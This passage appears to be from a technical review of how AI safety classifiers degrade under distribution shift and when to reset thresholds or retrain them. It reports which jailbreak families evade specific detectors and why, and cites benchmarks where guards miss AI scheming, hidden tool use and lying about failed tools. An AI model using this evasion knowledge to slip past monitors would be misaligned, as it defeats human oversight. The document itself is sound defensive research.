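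Covariate shift breaks this guarantee. Suppose 4% of English examples and 30% of Swahili ones exceed the cutoff. Coverage is 93.4% when 10% of traffic is Swahili, but falls to 83% when half is. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) weight the old examples and the new input by the density ratio w(x) before choosing the cutoff. This restores the guarantee if the density ratios are right.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an adaptation of this method on four safety classifiers, using 300 old labelled examples and a coverage target of 90%. The new inputs were public jailbreak prompts, paraphrased harmful prompts, or attacks with machine-optimised suffixes. A second classifier estimated the weights from the safety classifiers' internal representations, and Leong clipped them to between 0.1 and 10.

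For three of the four (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation), the second classifier separated old from new inputs perfectly, so it gave every old example almost no chance of being new. All 300 weights fell to the lower clipping limit of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they corrected nothing, but the software reported no error. The effective sample size was also about 300, the highest possible value, which normally suggests little shift. An operator should therefore check how many weights are at a clipping limit as well as the effective sample size.

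The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, did not collapse completely. Weighting raised its coverage by 39 points on paraphrases and 16 on public jailbreaks, but only 2 on the optimised suffixes, where nearly all of its weights were at the limit too.

A collapse can happen partly because the representations have too many dimensions for the number of examples. Leong randomly split unshifted prompts for Text-Moderation into "old" and "new" groups. The second classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did little better than chance on held-out prompts. Testing this classifier on held-out inputs would expose the problem, because it should still be able to tell the groups apart there if the shift is real.

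Leong then used principal component analysis to compress the representations to 32 dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. On the public jailbreaks, which Leong calls temporal shift, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights for both classifiers collapsed again.

These gains are weak evidence that weighting corrects covariate shift. All the old examples were benign and all the new ones were harmful, so the classes changed along with the texts. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained, which matters because a system can reach 100% coverage by always calling both labels plausible. Leong tested the compression's coverage on only one kind of shift. The experiment is much better evidence that the weights can collapse than that compression repairs the detector.

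### Inputs the old data never covered

If the labelled data contain no Swahili prompts, reweighting can't correct for their absence. Computing w(x) for a Swahili prompt would require dividing by zero, and an average over the labelled data would describe only the English half of the traffic. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows why a better estimator wouldn't help. The labelled data don't determine p(y|x) for inputs they don't contain, so an average that depends on those probabilities could take any value.

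An unfamiliar format can also remove the detector's ability to rank inputs. When Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and benign prompts in base64 or with simple letter-substitution ciphers, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than chance. Encoding only the harmful prompts gave 0.85 to 0.89, because the detector could pick up on the encoding itself. An operator who encodes only the attacks when testing a new format could easily mistake that higher score for an ability to recognise harm.

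A detector can partly cover a language that is missing from its training data. In *CREST* (2025), a guard trained on Hindi had an average F1 of 83.91 on Assamese, a related language, compared with 84.65 for one trained on Assamese itself. The same can be true of specialist subjects. When Choi and colleagues removed the financial, medical and legal examples from their guard's training data, its F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, still slightly above WildGuard's. To find out how much a detector has learned from related material, the operator has to label some harmful and benign inputs from the new language or subject. If the detector ranks them well, the operator can use the benign ones to set a new threshold.

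## When new attacks, harms or policies require retraining

Resetting or reweighting a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it helps only if the detector still ranks harmful inputs above benign ones. A new threshold is enough when a policy becomes stricter or looser along the scale the detector already uses, but if the policy draws a distinction the detector never learned, the operator needs new labels and new weights, or a guard model that takes the policy as text input. If a new attack or harm scores like benign traffic, the operator has to change the detector even though the policy is the same.

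### Changes of policy

In the earlier example, a platform extends its ban on detailed weapons instructions to vague ones. It only has to lower the threshold, because the detector already scores vague instructions just below the current one.

Suppose the platform allows people to scan their own networks for weaknesses and forbids them to scan anyone else's. The detector was trained to rank requests by how dangerous they look, but the new rule depends on who owns the network. Both kinds of request get about the same score, so no threshold separates them.

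A policy change can also restrict a whole new subject. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's description of safeguards that make its model less helpful with frontier language model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. A detector trained on cyberattacks would probably score such requests like any other engineering question. Dropping a subject is easier. If the detector scores each category of harm separately, the operator can ignore the score for a category that the new policy permits.

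Even when a change requires only a new threshold, some data needs relabelling. Suppose an operator with a 1% false-positive budget keeps 1,000 benign prompts and uses the tenth-highest score as the threshold. A stricter policy then forbids 15 of those prompts, which happen to have the 15 highest scores. If the operator forgets to remove them from the benign set, the threshold flags ten of the forbidden prompts, misses the other five and flags no benign prompts.

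### Attacks that stay below the threshold

*Beyond AUROC* shows how much a detector can miss when its threshold is right and the policy hasn't changed. The study tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model it records how the two kinds are interleaved among the prompt's nearest neighbours, and an anomaly detector then scores how unusual the pattern is for a benign prompt.
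- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states.
- A linear probe, trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts, classifies the hidden states directly.

The baseline was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The researchers ran all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, using published prompts from twelve families of jailbreaks. None of the attackers had adapted to the detectors.

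MTK is the detector that far exceeded its 5% FPR budget on real users' prompts when its threshold was set on curated ones. On Llama-2, that threshold gave an average TPR of 96.5% across the twelve families, at an FPR of 23.6%. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the FPR to 5.4% and the average TPR to 57.0%, so much of the apparent detection had come from flagging too many prompts of all kinds.

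The averages also hide large differences between attack families. These are some of MTK's results after the reset.

| Attack family | Language model | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| DrAttack | Llama-2 | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| DrAttack | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |

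DrAttack has almost the same AUROC on Llama-2 and Mistral, but MTK catches nearly five times as much of it on Llama-2.

The published SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so the researchers built 850 SAA prompts from different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the researchers removed part of the attack but kept the requests, MTK caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on these models the attack had hidden requests that MTK could otherwise detect. On Vicuna, MTK caught only 6.7% even with that part removed.

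### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

A detector can miss an attack family because it ranks the family badly, which the study calls a ranking failure. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, little better than chance. HiddenDetect's AUROC on the same model was 0.090, so SAA prompts nearly always scored below benign ones.

MTK has trouble with SAA on Llama-2 and Llama-3 at its operating point because the attacks score higher than most benign prompts, but not higher than the few percent that determine the threshold. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 94% of benign prompts. The AUROC is then 0.94, but the detector catches none of the attacks at an FPR of 5% and all of them at 7%. If attack and benign scores instead followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with the same AUROC would catch about 71% of the attacks at an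 FPR of 5%.

MTK on Llama-2 comes close to this extreme case. As its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, its TPR for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%. When a family's scores are bunched just below the threshold, a slightly larger FPR budget can be enough for the detector to catch them, and so can chance variation in the benign prompts used to set the threshold. The operator should therefore plot each family's TPR over a range of budgets before deciding that the detector needs new weights.

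After this kind of failure, the threshold is already as low as the false-positive budget allows. An operator who can't raise the budget therefore needs different scores to catch the family, just as after a ranking failure. Stricter budgets make this more common. At a target FPR of 1%, no internal detector averaged a TPR above 41.6% on any of the four models, although average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

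### Changing the reference examples

The researchers tried to repair MTK without changing the language model. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, none of them from the test set, then refitted the anomaly detector and reset the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each cell gives the true positive rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

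| Language model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |

On Llama-3, the classifier missed almost all SAA attacks before the repair and caught all of them afterward, but its detection of the other families fell by about six percentage points. If the other families are equally common, the repaired classifier catches more attacks overall once SAA makes up more than about 5.5% of all attacks. On Llama-2, the ordinary replacements lowered detection of the other families just as much, so the SAA-like prompts probably didn't cause that loss. On Mistral, the repair lowered detection of SAA and ruined detection of everything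 else.

The choice of reference prompts can change detection unpredictably, even when no one is deliberately repairing the detector. When the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and drew new reference prompts at random, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the earlier table came from the released configuration, while the median over 50 random seeds was about 30%. An operator who changes the reference prompts should try several draws and test every known attack family on each.

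Three malicious reference prompts with formatting errors raised MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2, and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered it. Cleaning a reference set can therefore weaken a detector. That doesn't justify keeping the errors, but it is a reason to retest the detector after removing them.

### Harms missing from the training data

Published attacks are a poor test of how a detector handles unforeseen inputs, because its developers may already have trained it on those attacks. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models and leaving seven kinds of failure out of the safety training data. They then used their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), to test whether the guards recognised those failures.

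The guard was trained on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They also tried adding two anomaly detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is instead of how harmful it is. One uses perplexity, and the other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's hidden states lie from those of safe training conversations, relative to their normal variation. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) for guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

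| Type of failure | Guard alone | Guard with both anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Harms like those in the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

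The guard's average over the seven unforeseen failures is 31%, and the anomaly detectors raise it to 39%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar harms.) Most of the gain comes from failures the guard already caught some of the time. The anomaly detectors make almost no difference on tool deception and insecure code.

Feng and colleagues give a plausible reason for one of these misses. In the training data, every call to an outside tool succeeded, and every conversation with such a call was labeled "safe". The guard seems to have learned that conversations with tool calls are safe, so it passed ones in which a call failed and the assistant lied about it. These figures don't show whether a looser budget would have helped, because a ranking failure and an operating-point failure can produce the same TPR at one threshold.

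A detector trained on a wide range of harms may still need examples of a new one. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven held-out failures and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained a separate guard on each of the six and counted a conversation as caught if any of those guards flagged it. Training on all six together worked much better for scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the other failures.

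### Could a model update destroy the ranking?

A model update could in principle do the same damage as a new attack to detectors that read hidden states. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, and that operators should retrain these detectors after every update. They trained a linear classifier to find toxic comments from the hidden states of two Qwen models, then added artificial noise to the states. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, or chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

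The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes a setting of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but its formula adds an independent random error of that size to each of the 896 coordinates of a vector of length 1. Together these errors have a length of about 0.6, which turns the vector by about 31 degrees.

The researchers also report that AUROC collapsed in one version of the test where they added the same small vector to every hidden state. This result is hard to reconcile with the method, because adding that vector should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect their order.

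The real updates that Shire and Kim tested hardly changed AUROC, even when they changed the FPR substantially. The noise experiment is therefore weak evidence that operators must retrain after every update. It does show that a classifier can remain confident after losing its ability to rank harmful content above harmless content, so average confidence is a poor way to detect that loss.

### Refitting the last layer

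Retraining doesn't have to mean training a whole new detector. Many detectors compute their score from a list of features h as

score = w · h + b,

where w gives each feature a weight. Changing b moves every score by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. Changing w can change the ranking. Refitting w and b while leaving the layers below alone takes little computing time, and for a linear probe these are the only weights there are.

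Suppose a detector's features include one that responds to explicit requests for harm and one that responds to disguises. On benign prompts, the two features are independent and each follows N(0,1). Old attacks raise the mean of the explicitness feature to 3, while a new attack raises only the mean of the disguise feature, also to 3. The old probe uses only the explicitness feature. The table compares different repairs at an overall FPR of 1%.

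| Detector | Old attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 75% | 1% |
| Probe refitted on the new attack only | 1% | 75% |
| Probe refitted on both, with equal weights | 42% | 42% |
| Separate probes for each, with an FPR of about 0.5% each | 67% | 67% |

A linear probe refitted only on the new attack loses the ability to detect the old ones, so the training data must include both. Even then, the probe combines both features into a single weighted sum, and the added noise lowers detection of the old attacks from 75% to 42%. A small neural network could learn to flag a prompt when either feature is high, but it would need more examples than a linear probe.

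The operator also has to reset the threshold after refitting. If the new probe gives each feature a weight of 1, the spread of benign scores grows by a factor of √2, and the old threshold of 2.33 flags 5% of benign prompts instead of 1%. Returning to 1% would require a threshold of about 3.29. The operator needs to set it using benign prompts that were not used for refitting, since a classifier usually separates its own training examples better than new ones.

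The number of labelled attacks needed for a refit depends on the number of features and how distinctive the attack is. The linear probe in *Beyond AUROC* was trained on 1,600 labelled prompts and did very well on held-out prompts of the same kinds, but it missed many of the attacks from families absent from its training data. Cross-validation on old attacks is therefore a poor way to predict performance on new ones.

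Refitting also works only if the features still contain the information needed to classify the inputs. The artificial damage in Varshney's experiments left that information in the hidden states, so a retrained probe recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. An operator can check this for a new attack by fitting a fresh probe to a few hundred labelled examples and measuring its AUROC on others. If the new probe's AUROC is near chance, the operator probably needs to use a different layer or train more of the network.

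### Adding a second detector

An operator can keep the old detector unchanged and add another that covers what it misses. If the system flags an input whenever either detector does, it still catches everything the old detector caught at the old threshold. The overall FPR is at most the sum of the two detectors' FPRs, so an operator with a fixed FPR budget has to split it between them, as in the last row of the table above.

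The extra detector can be crude. On Llama-3, the perplexity baseline in the jailbreak study caught every SAA prompt at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.0%, though it caught an average of only 16% of prompts per attack family. MTK caught an average of 74% per family at an FPR of 3.2%, but almost no SAA prompts. Flagging every prompt that either detector flags would catch all the SAA prompts and everything MTK already caught, while flagging at most 4.2% of benign prompts.

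The two detectors need to make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that an ensemble of five guards trained on the same data caught slightly fewer of the unforeseen failures than a single guard, because the five gave very similar scores.

Anomaly detectors need only safe examples, so an operator can add one before seeing any new attack. However, they also raise false alarms on anything unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the guard's training data. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with both anomaly detectors added, it flagged 97.8%. If Swahili made up 1% of a service's traffic, this would roughly double a false positive rate of 1%.

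Adding only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut the false alarm rate of the guard with that detector from 98.4% to 7.6%, while overall detection stayed about the same. The new rate is still well above the budget. The change also makes the detector less likely to flag Swahili conversations in general, so it could miss more harmful ones.

A two-stage system like the one Cunningham and colleagues built can't catch an attack that its first stage misses, unless the operator retrains that stage or sets it to flag more. Sometimes the detector instead requires more of the conversation as input. Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for prompts and responses with one that reads each response together with its prompt. Successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half, but the computation required rose by 50%, so Anthropic then built the two-stage system.

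### Self-assessment at Anthropic

A second detector can also help retrain the first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude judges each conversation right after responding. A short added instruction prompts it to state whether the user may be asking for something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review the conversation, and whether it refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

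At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both systems missed.

Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of the system, in one case a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations concerning child abuse. In another, a group used Claude to automate romance and investment scams. The system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with many serious flags to the safety team, so it can find a large operation even if it misses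 many of its conversations.

Self-assessment also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. An obvious way to improve a classifier with a second detector is to label the inputs on which the two disagree. The detector in the running example passes 50 harmful inputs per 100,000, along with about 97,500 benign ones. A reviewer who sampled these at random would find one harmful input in about 1,950. Suppose a second detector has a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It would flag about 39 of the missed harmful inputs and 975 of the benign ones, so a reviewer who sampled from the flagged inputs would find one harmful input in 26.

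In practice the errors won't be fully independent, so the gain will be smaller. An attack that fools both detectors never reaches the reviewer, so this method of collecting labels can't replace other ways of finding new attacks.

The same system was much less effective at blocking requests in real time. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who can see what gets blocked keep rewording the request until something passes. A detector that runs silently gives them no such feedback. An operator should therefore test a second detector in the role it will serve.

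### Guards that read the policy

If the policy changes often, the operator can use a language model that receives the policy as text along with each input, so that changing a rule means editing a document. This suits distinctions such as who owns a network, if the conversation or the operator's instructions contain the answer. Anthropic's self-assessment can do something similar, according to 凤凰网. An administrator can add a note that a user is authorised to look for weaknesses in a particular open-source system, and Claude then accepts work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

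A guard like this needs no training labels for the new rule, but the operator still needs labelled examples to check that the guard applies the rule as intended. Any edit to the policy can change the scores of unrelated inputs, so the operator should rerun the benign prompts and reset the threshold after each edit.

A general ability to follow instructions isn't enough to replace safety training. Feng and colleagues took language models that had been trained to follow instructions, but not on labelled safety data, and had them rate how well each conversation complied with a written set of principles. At an FPR of 1%, Gemma 2 9B caught 50% of familiar harms and 14% of unforeseen ones, against 91% and 31% for the trained guard. The models sometimes gave safe conversations very poor ratings, so keeping the FPR at 1% required a strict threshold. They did better than the guard on hidden tool use,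 catching 14.7% of cases compared with 2.8%.

Much stronger models seem to do better. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Detection of the missing harm barely fell, and stayed above 80% for fraud. The smallest of the four models caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. So the poor results with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from 2024, probably understate what a current frontier model can do with a written policy.

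Running such models on every conversation takes a lot of computing power. 凤凰网 reports that having a separate model reread long conversations and safety rules can use up to nearly a quarter of a system's computing power, compared with less than 2% for self-assessment. Anthropic instead uses a strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a teacher. It reads the full rules and writes example assessments, which other Claude models learn to imitate. Similarly, an operator that changes its policy could have a strong model relabel old conversations, then retrain a small detector on the new labels. The detector will also learn the teacher's mistakes, so people should check a sample of the labels, especially those near the new policy boundary.

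Giving a guard the policy as input helps more when the rules change than when attackers find new ways to disguise harmful content. If the guard doesn't detect that a story contains instructions for a weapon, a clearer rule against weapons won't help much.

### Full retraining

When the features no longer separate the classes and a second detector isn't enough, the operator has to train more of the network on new data. Because this can change the ranking of every input, it can improve detection more than the other fixes, but it also risks losing more of the old coverage. The training data should include earlier attacks and difficult benign prompts as well as the new attack. Before deployment, the operator should reset the threshold using fresh benign prompts, then compare the old and new detectors' TPR on each attack family at the same FPR. If the detectors were compared at their old thresholds,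 a higher TPR could come from a higher FPR rather than better ranking.

Attackers may not leave much time for retraining. Anthropic compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with people who had tried to beat its biological weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September 2026. The automated system equalled or beat the best human submission on each of eight test questions against each of three generations of the classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. An operator with a similar system can run it against each retrained detector before release and add the jailbreaks it finds to the next round of training.

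## Deciding with unlabelled alarms and a labelled audit

Retraining is expensive, so an operator wants evidence that a cheaper repair won't work before doing it. The operator can detect a change quickly and at almost no cost from unlabelled traffic, but usually has to label some of that traffic to find out what changed.

### What unlabelled traffic can show

The simplest alarm compares the detector's recent scores with a stored reference sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. If 97% of reference scores but only 90% of recent ones fall below 0.4, the gap is at least 0.07. The operator raises an alarm when a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

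Lipton and colleagues prove that under prior shift, where inputs within each class look the same as before, the distribution of the detector's outputs changes if and only if the class shares change, provided the confusion matrix is invertible. The operator can therefore test for a change in the harmful share by comparing the flag rates from two periods. In the running example, a rise in the harmful share from 0.5% to 1% moves the flag rate from 2.44% to 2.88%. The operator needs about 21,000 inputs from each period for an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level.

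A test on scores can stay silent even though the inputs have changed. As Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, many different sets of inputs can produce the same summary statistic. Their alternative, the Detectron, looks for disagreement between classifiers:

1. Train new classifiers that match the deployed one on its training data but contradict it as often as possible on the new inputs.
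2. Do the same with unseen inputs from the source, as a baseline.
3. Raise an alarm if the new classifiers manage to contradict the deployed one much more often on the new inputs than on the baseline.

Frequent contradiction means that the training data don't determine the right answers for the new inputs. On images and tabular data, the Detectron outperformed existing tests, particularly when it had as few as ten new inputs. It needs repeated training, which takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a large guard model. The test also doesn't show that the deployed classifier's answers are wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only shift an operator can identify without labels, but this overstates what unlabelled data can show. They can reveal that the mix of inputs has changed, but prior shift changes the mix too.

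Comparing the detector with a second, existing classifier takes no training. Leong collected 49 prompts with machine-optimised suffixes that a DeBERTa classifier scored as safe. An alarm that fired when the two classifiers disagreed by an unusually large amount caught 37 of them with Llama Guard as the second classifier and 46 with Text-Moderation. This protection weakens if attackers can optimise against both classifiers. In a related test on two DeBERTa versions, an attacker with both sets of weights fooled both versions on 6 of the 13 prompts they had originally scored as harmful.

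### How a score alarm performed

Leong also tested a KS alarm on the four classifiers from the conformal prediction experiment, using five kinds of input change. Each stream contained 500 benign prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The alarm compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores in the stream.

All 800 streams eventually set off the alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm stayed quiet before the change and also on a matching stream with no change. The alarm met this standard in 694 cases (86.8%), and the other 106 were all false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs.

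These were easy conditions, because every input after the change came from the new source. When changed inputs made up only part of the traffic, the KS alarm detected them four times in five only once they reached about 20%. In a simulation, CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, achieved the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 inputs. But when Leong ran CUSUM twice on mixed benign traffic, it gave a false alarm on every stream in one run, while its false-alarm rate barely changed in the other.

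Ordinary variety in benign traffic also set off the KS alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform benign prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, false alarms on DeBERTa rose from 4.3% of streams to 23.4%. Choosing the alarm threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. At a rate of 2% per 500 inputs, a service with a million inputs a day would still get about 40 false alarms daily, so the operator has to choose a threshold that limits false alarms over a period much longer than 500 inputs.

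It is hard to tell from an alarm alone what caused it. One of the experiment's five changes hid harmful passages inside long, harmless texts, but the software accidentally cut each text to its first 1,000 characters. This left only harmless material in 200 of the 300 texts, and the alarm still went off. In another test, Leong streamed 22 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa. The alarm on DeBERTa's own scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, partly because there were so few and partly because most of them scored like benign prompts.

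An alarm may therefore mean more harm or only different wording, and the absence of an alarm may mean that an attack is working. If the operator has just replaced the language model, rescoring stored benign prompts can show whether the FPR has changed. Identifying most other causes requires labels.

### One histogram with two explanations

Suppose 1% of last month's traffic was harmful. The detector gave high scores to 60% of harmful inputs and 0.2% of benign ones, and middling scores to 30% of harmful inputs and 1.8% of benign ones. It flags both bands, so its TPR was 90% and its FPR 2%. This month the operator sees fewer high scores. Half of the harmful users may have left, or they may all have stayed, with half of the harmful inputs now disguised so that they score like benign ones.

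| Score band | Inputs last month | Inputs this month | Harmful this month if half of the harmful users left | Harmful this month if half of the harmful inputs are disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 798 | 499 | 300 | 301 |
| Middle | 2,082 | 1,941 | 150 | 159 |
| Low, not flagged | 97,120 | 97,560 | 50 | 540 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both explanations fit this month's scores exactly. If the harmful users left, the TPR is still 90% and an operator with a false-positive budget can leave the detector unchanged. If the disguise explanation is correct, the TPR has fallen to 46%.

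Reviewing only flagged inputs would hardly help distinguish the two explanations, because precision is 18% under one and 19% under the other. They differ much more in the unflagged traffic, where one input in 1,951 is harmful under the first explanation and one in 181 under the second. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged inputs would contain about one harmful input under the first and about eleven under the second.

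Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. If the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way, two situations can produce the same labelled source data and unlabelled traffic but require different thresholds, so the operator can't tell which threshold is needed by collecting more unlabelled traffic.

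### How many labels an audit needs

The simplest audit is to label a random sample of current traffic. At a harmful share of 0.5%, 20,000 labels yield about 100 harmful inputs. If the detector flagged 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from 83% to 94%. The sample also includes about 19,900 benign inputs, enough to measure an FPR of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points.

An operator who wants to know what kinds of harm the classifier misses needs many more labels. If about one in 1,950 unflagged inputs is harmful, finding 100 harmful ones takes about 195,000 labels.

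Sampling by score can reduce the number of labels needed when the harmful inputs the detector misses score just below the threshold. In the normal example, with a threshold of 2.33, 91% of missed harmful inputs score between 1 and 2.33, compared with 15% of benign inputs. A reviewer finds one missed input per 131 labels in this band, compared with one per 785 in all unflagged traffic.

The operator then has to correct for having sampled some bands more heavily. If a band b contains N<sub>b</sub> inputs, and reviewers label n<sub>b</sub> of them and find h<sub>b</sub> harmful, then

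estimated harmful inputs = Σ N<sub>b</sub> × h<sub>b</sub>/n<sub>b</sub>.

Wu and Resnick suggest either sampling equally at every score or using Neyman allocation, which divides the labels among score bands in proportion to each band's size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the normal example with a 0.5% harmful share, Neyman allocation puts 21% of the labels on flagged inputs, 45% on the band just below the threshold and 34% on the rest.

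Score-based sampling works well on some real data. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests it on a classifier used to find rare paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the TPR estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

Neyman allocation requires guessing each band's harmful share before labelling begins. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, avoid this by giving each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, they favour inputs that the classifier's scores suggest it got wrong, then reweight to correct for this. With 100 labels on MNIST, the squared error of the estimated error rate was one-ninth of that from random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without grouping was slightly worse than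 random sampling, because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. Adding grouping gave a 1.65-fold gain over random sampling.

### Harms that score low

Score-based sampling helps least with well-disguised attacks, which matter most for a decision to retrain, because they score much like ordinary inputs. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 inputs from the low band in the histogram example and find no harm. The harmful share of that band could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 290 missed harmful inputs per 100,000 total inputs. If the detector flags 450 harmful inputs in the same 100,000, its TPR could be as low as 61%.

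At a minimum, every input needs some chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It draws a sample every day, with each item's chance of selection proportional to

views × (risk score + ε),

where the small constant ε keeps items with very low scores in the sample. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A low-scoring violation therefore counts heavily if it turns up, which makes the estimate noisy but not biased.

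Other sources can supply missed examples faster, but each provides narrower information. Red-team prompts, which testers write to get past the detector, measure its TPR on the attacks those testers thought of, but not how common those attacks are. User reports can reveal a harm that nobody anticipated, but Dobi and colleagues note that people don't report content they were looking for. On Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with measured prevalence. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the person who asked for the harmful content is usually the only one who could report it.

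A stronger language model can label far more traffic than people can. Pinterest's system uses one, and Dobi and colleagues report that it cut costs more than tenfold compared with human review. For rare harms, however, false positives can make up much of what the model flags. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

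The effect on a measured TPR is just as bad, because most benign inputs are unflagged and any that the judge wrongly labels harmful are counted as misses. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly labels 0.1% of benign ones as harmful. In the running example, it would label 407 flagged inputs and 143 unflagged inputs as harmful, but 98 of the unflagged ones would be benign. The measured TPR would be 74% instead of 90%.

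People can remove most of this error by checking every unflagged input that the judge marks as harmful, which here means 143 per 100,000. They also need to label a random sample of the inputs the judge passed, because a disguise that gets an input past the detector may also get it past the judge. Dobi and colleagues measure the judge's error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample, since the rates on a convenient test set may be quite different.

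*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) combines the two kinds of label differently. It averages the automatic labels over a whole group, then adds the average difference (human label minus automatic label) on the items that people checked. If a judge marks 0.15% of unflagged traffic as harmful, but overstates harm by 0.10 percentage points on the checked items, the corrected share is 0.05%. This method uses the judge's labels without assuming that its harm rate is correct, but people still have to check enough items to measure a very small difference.

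### Separate labels for each kind of harm

A detector can have a good overall TPR and still miss almost every example of one type of harm. Han and colleagues found a similar problem in image classification. When they moved a classifier from clip art to photographs, its sets of plausible labels contained the right label 98% of the time on average, but only 19% of the time for the worst class.

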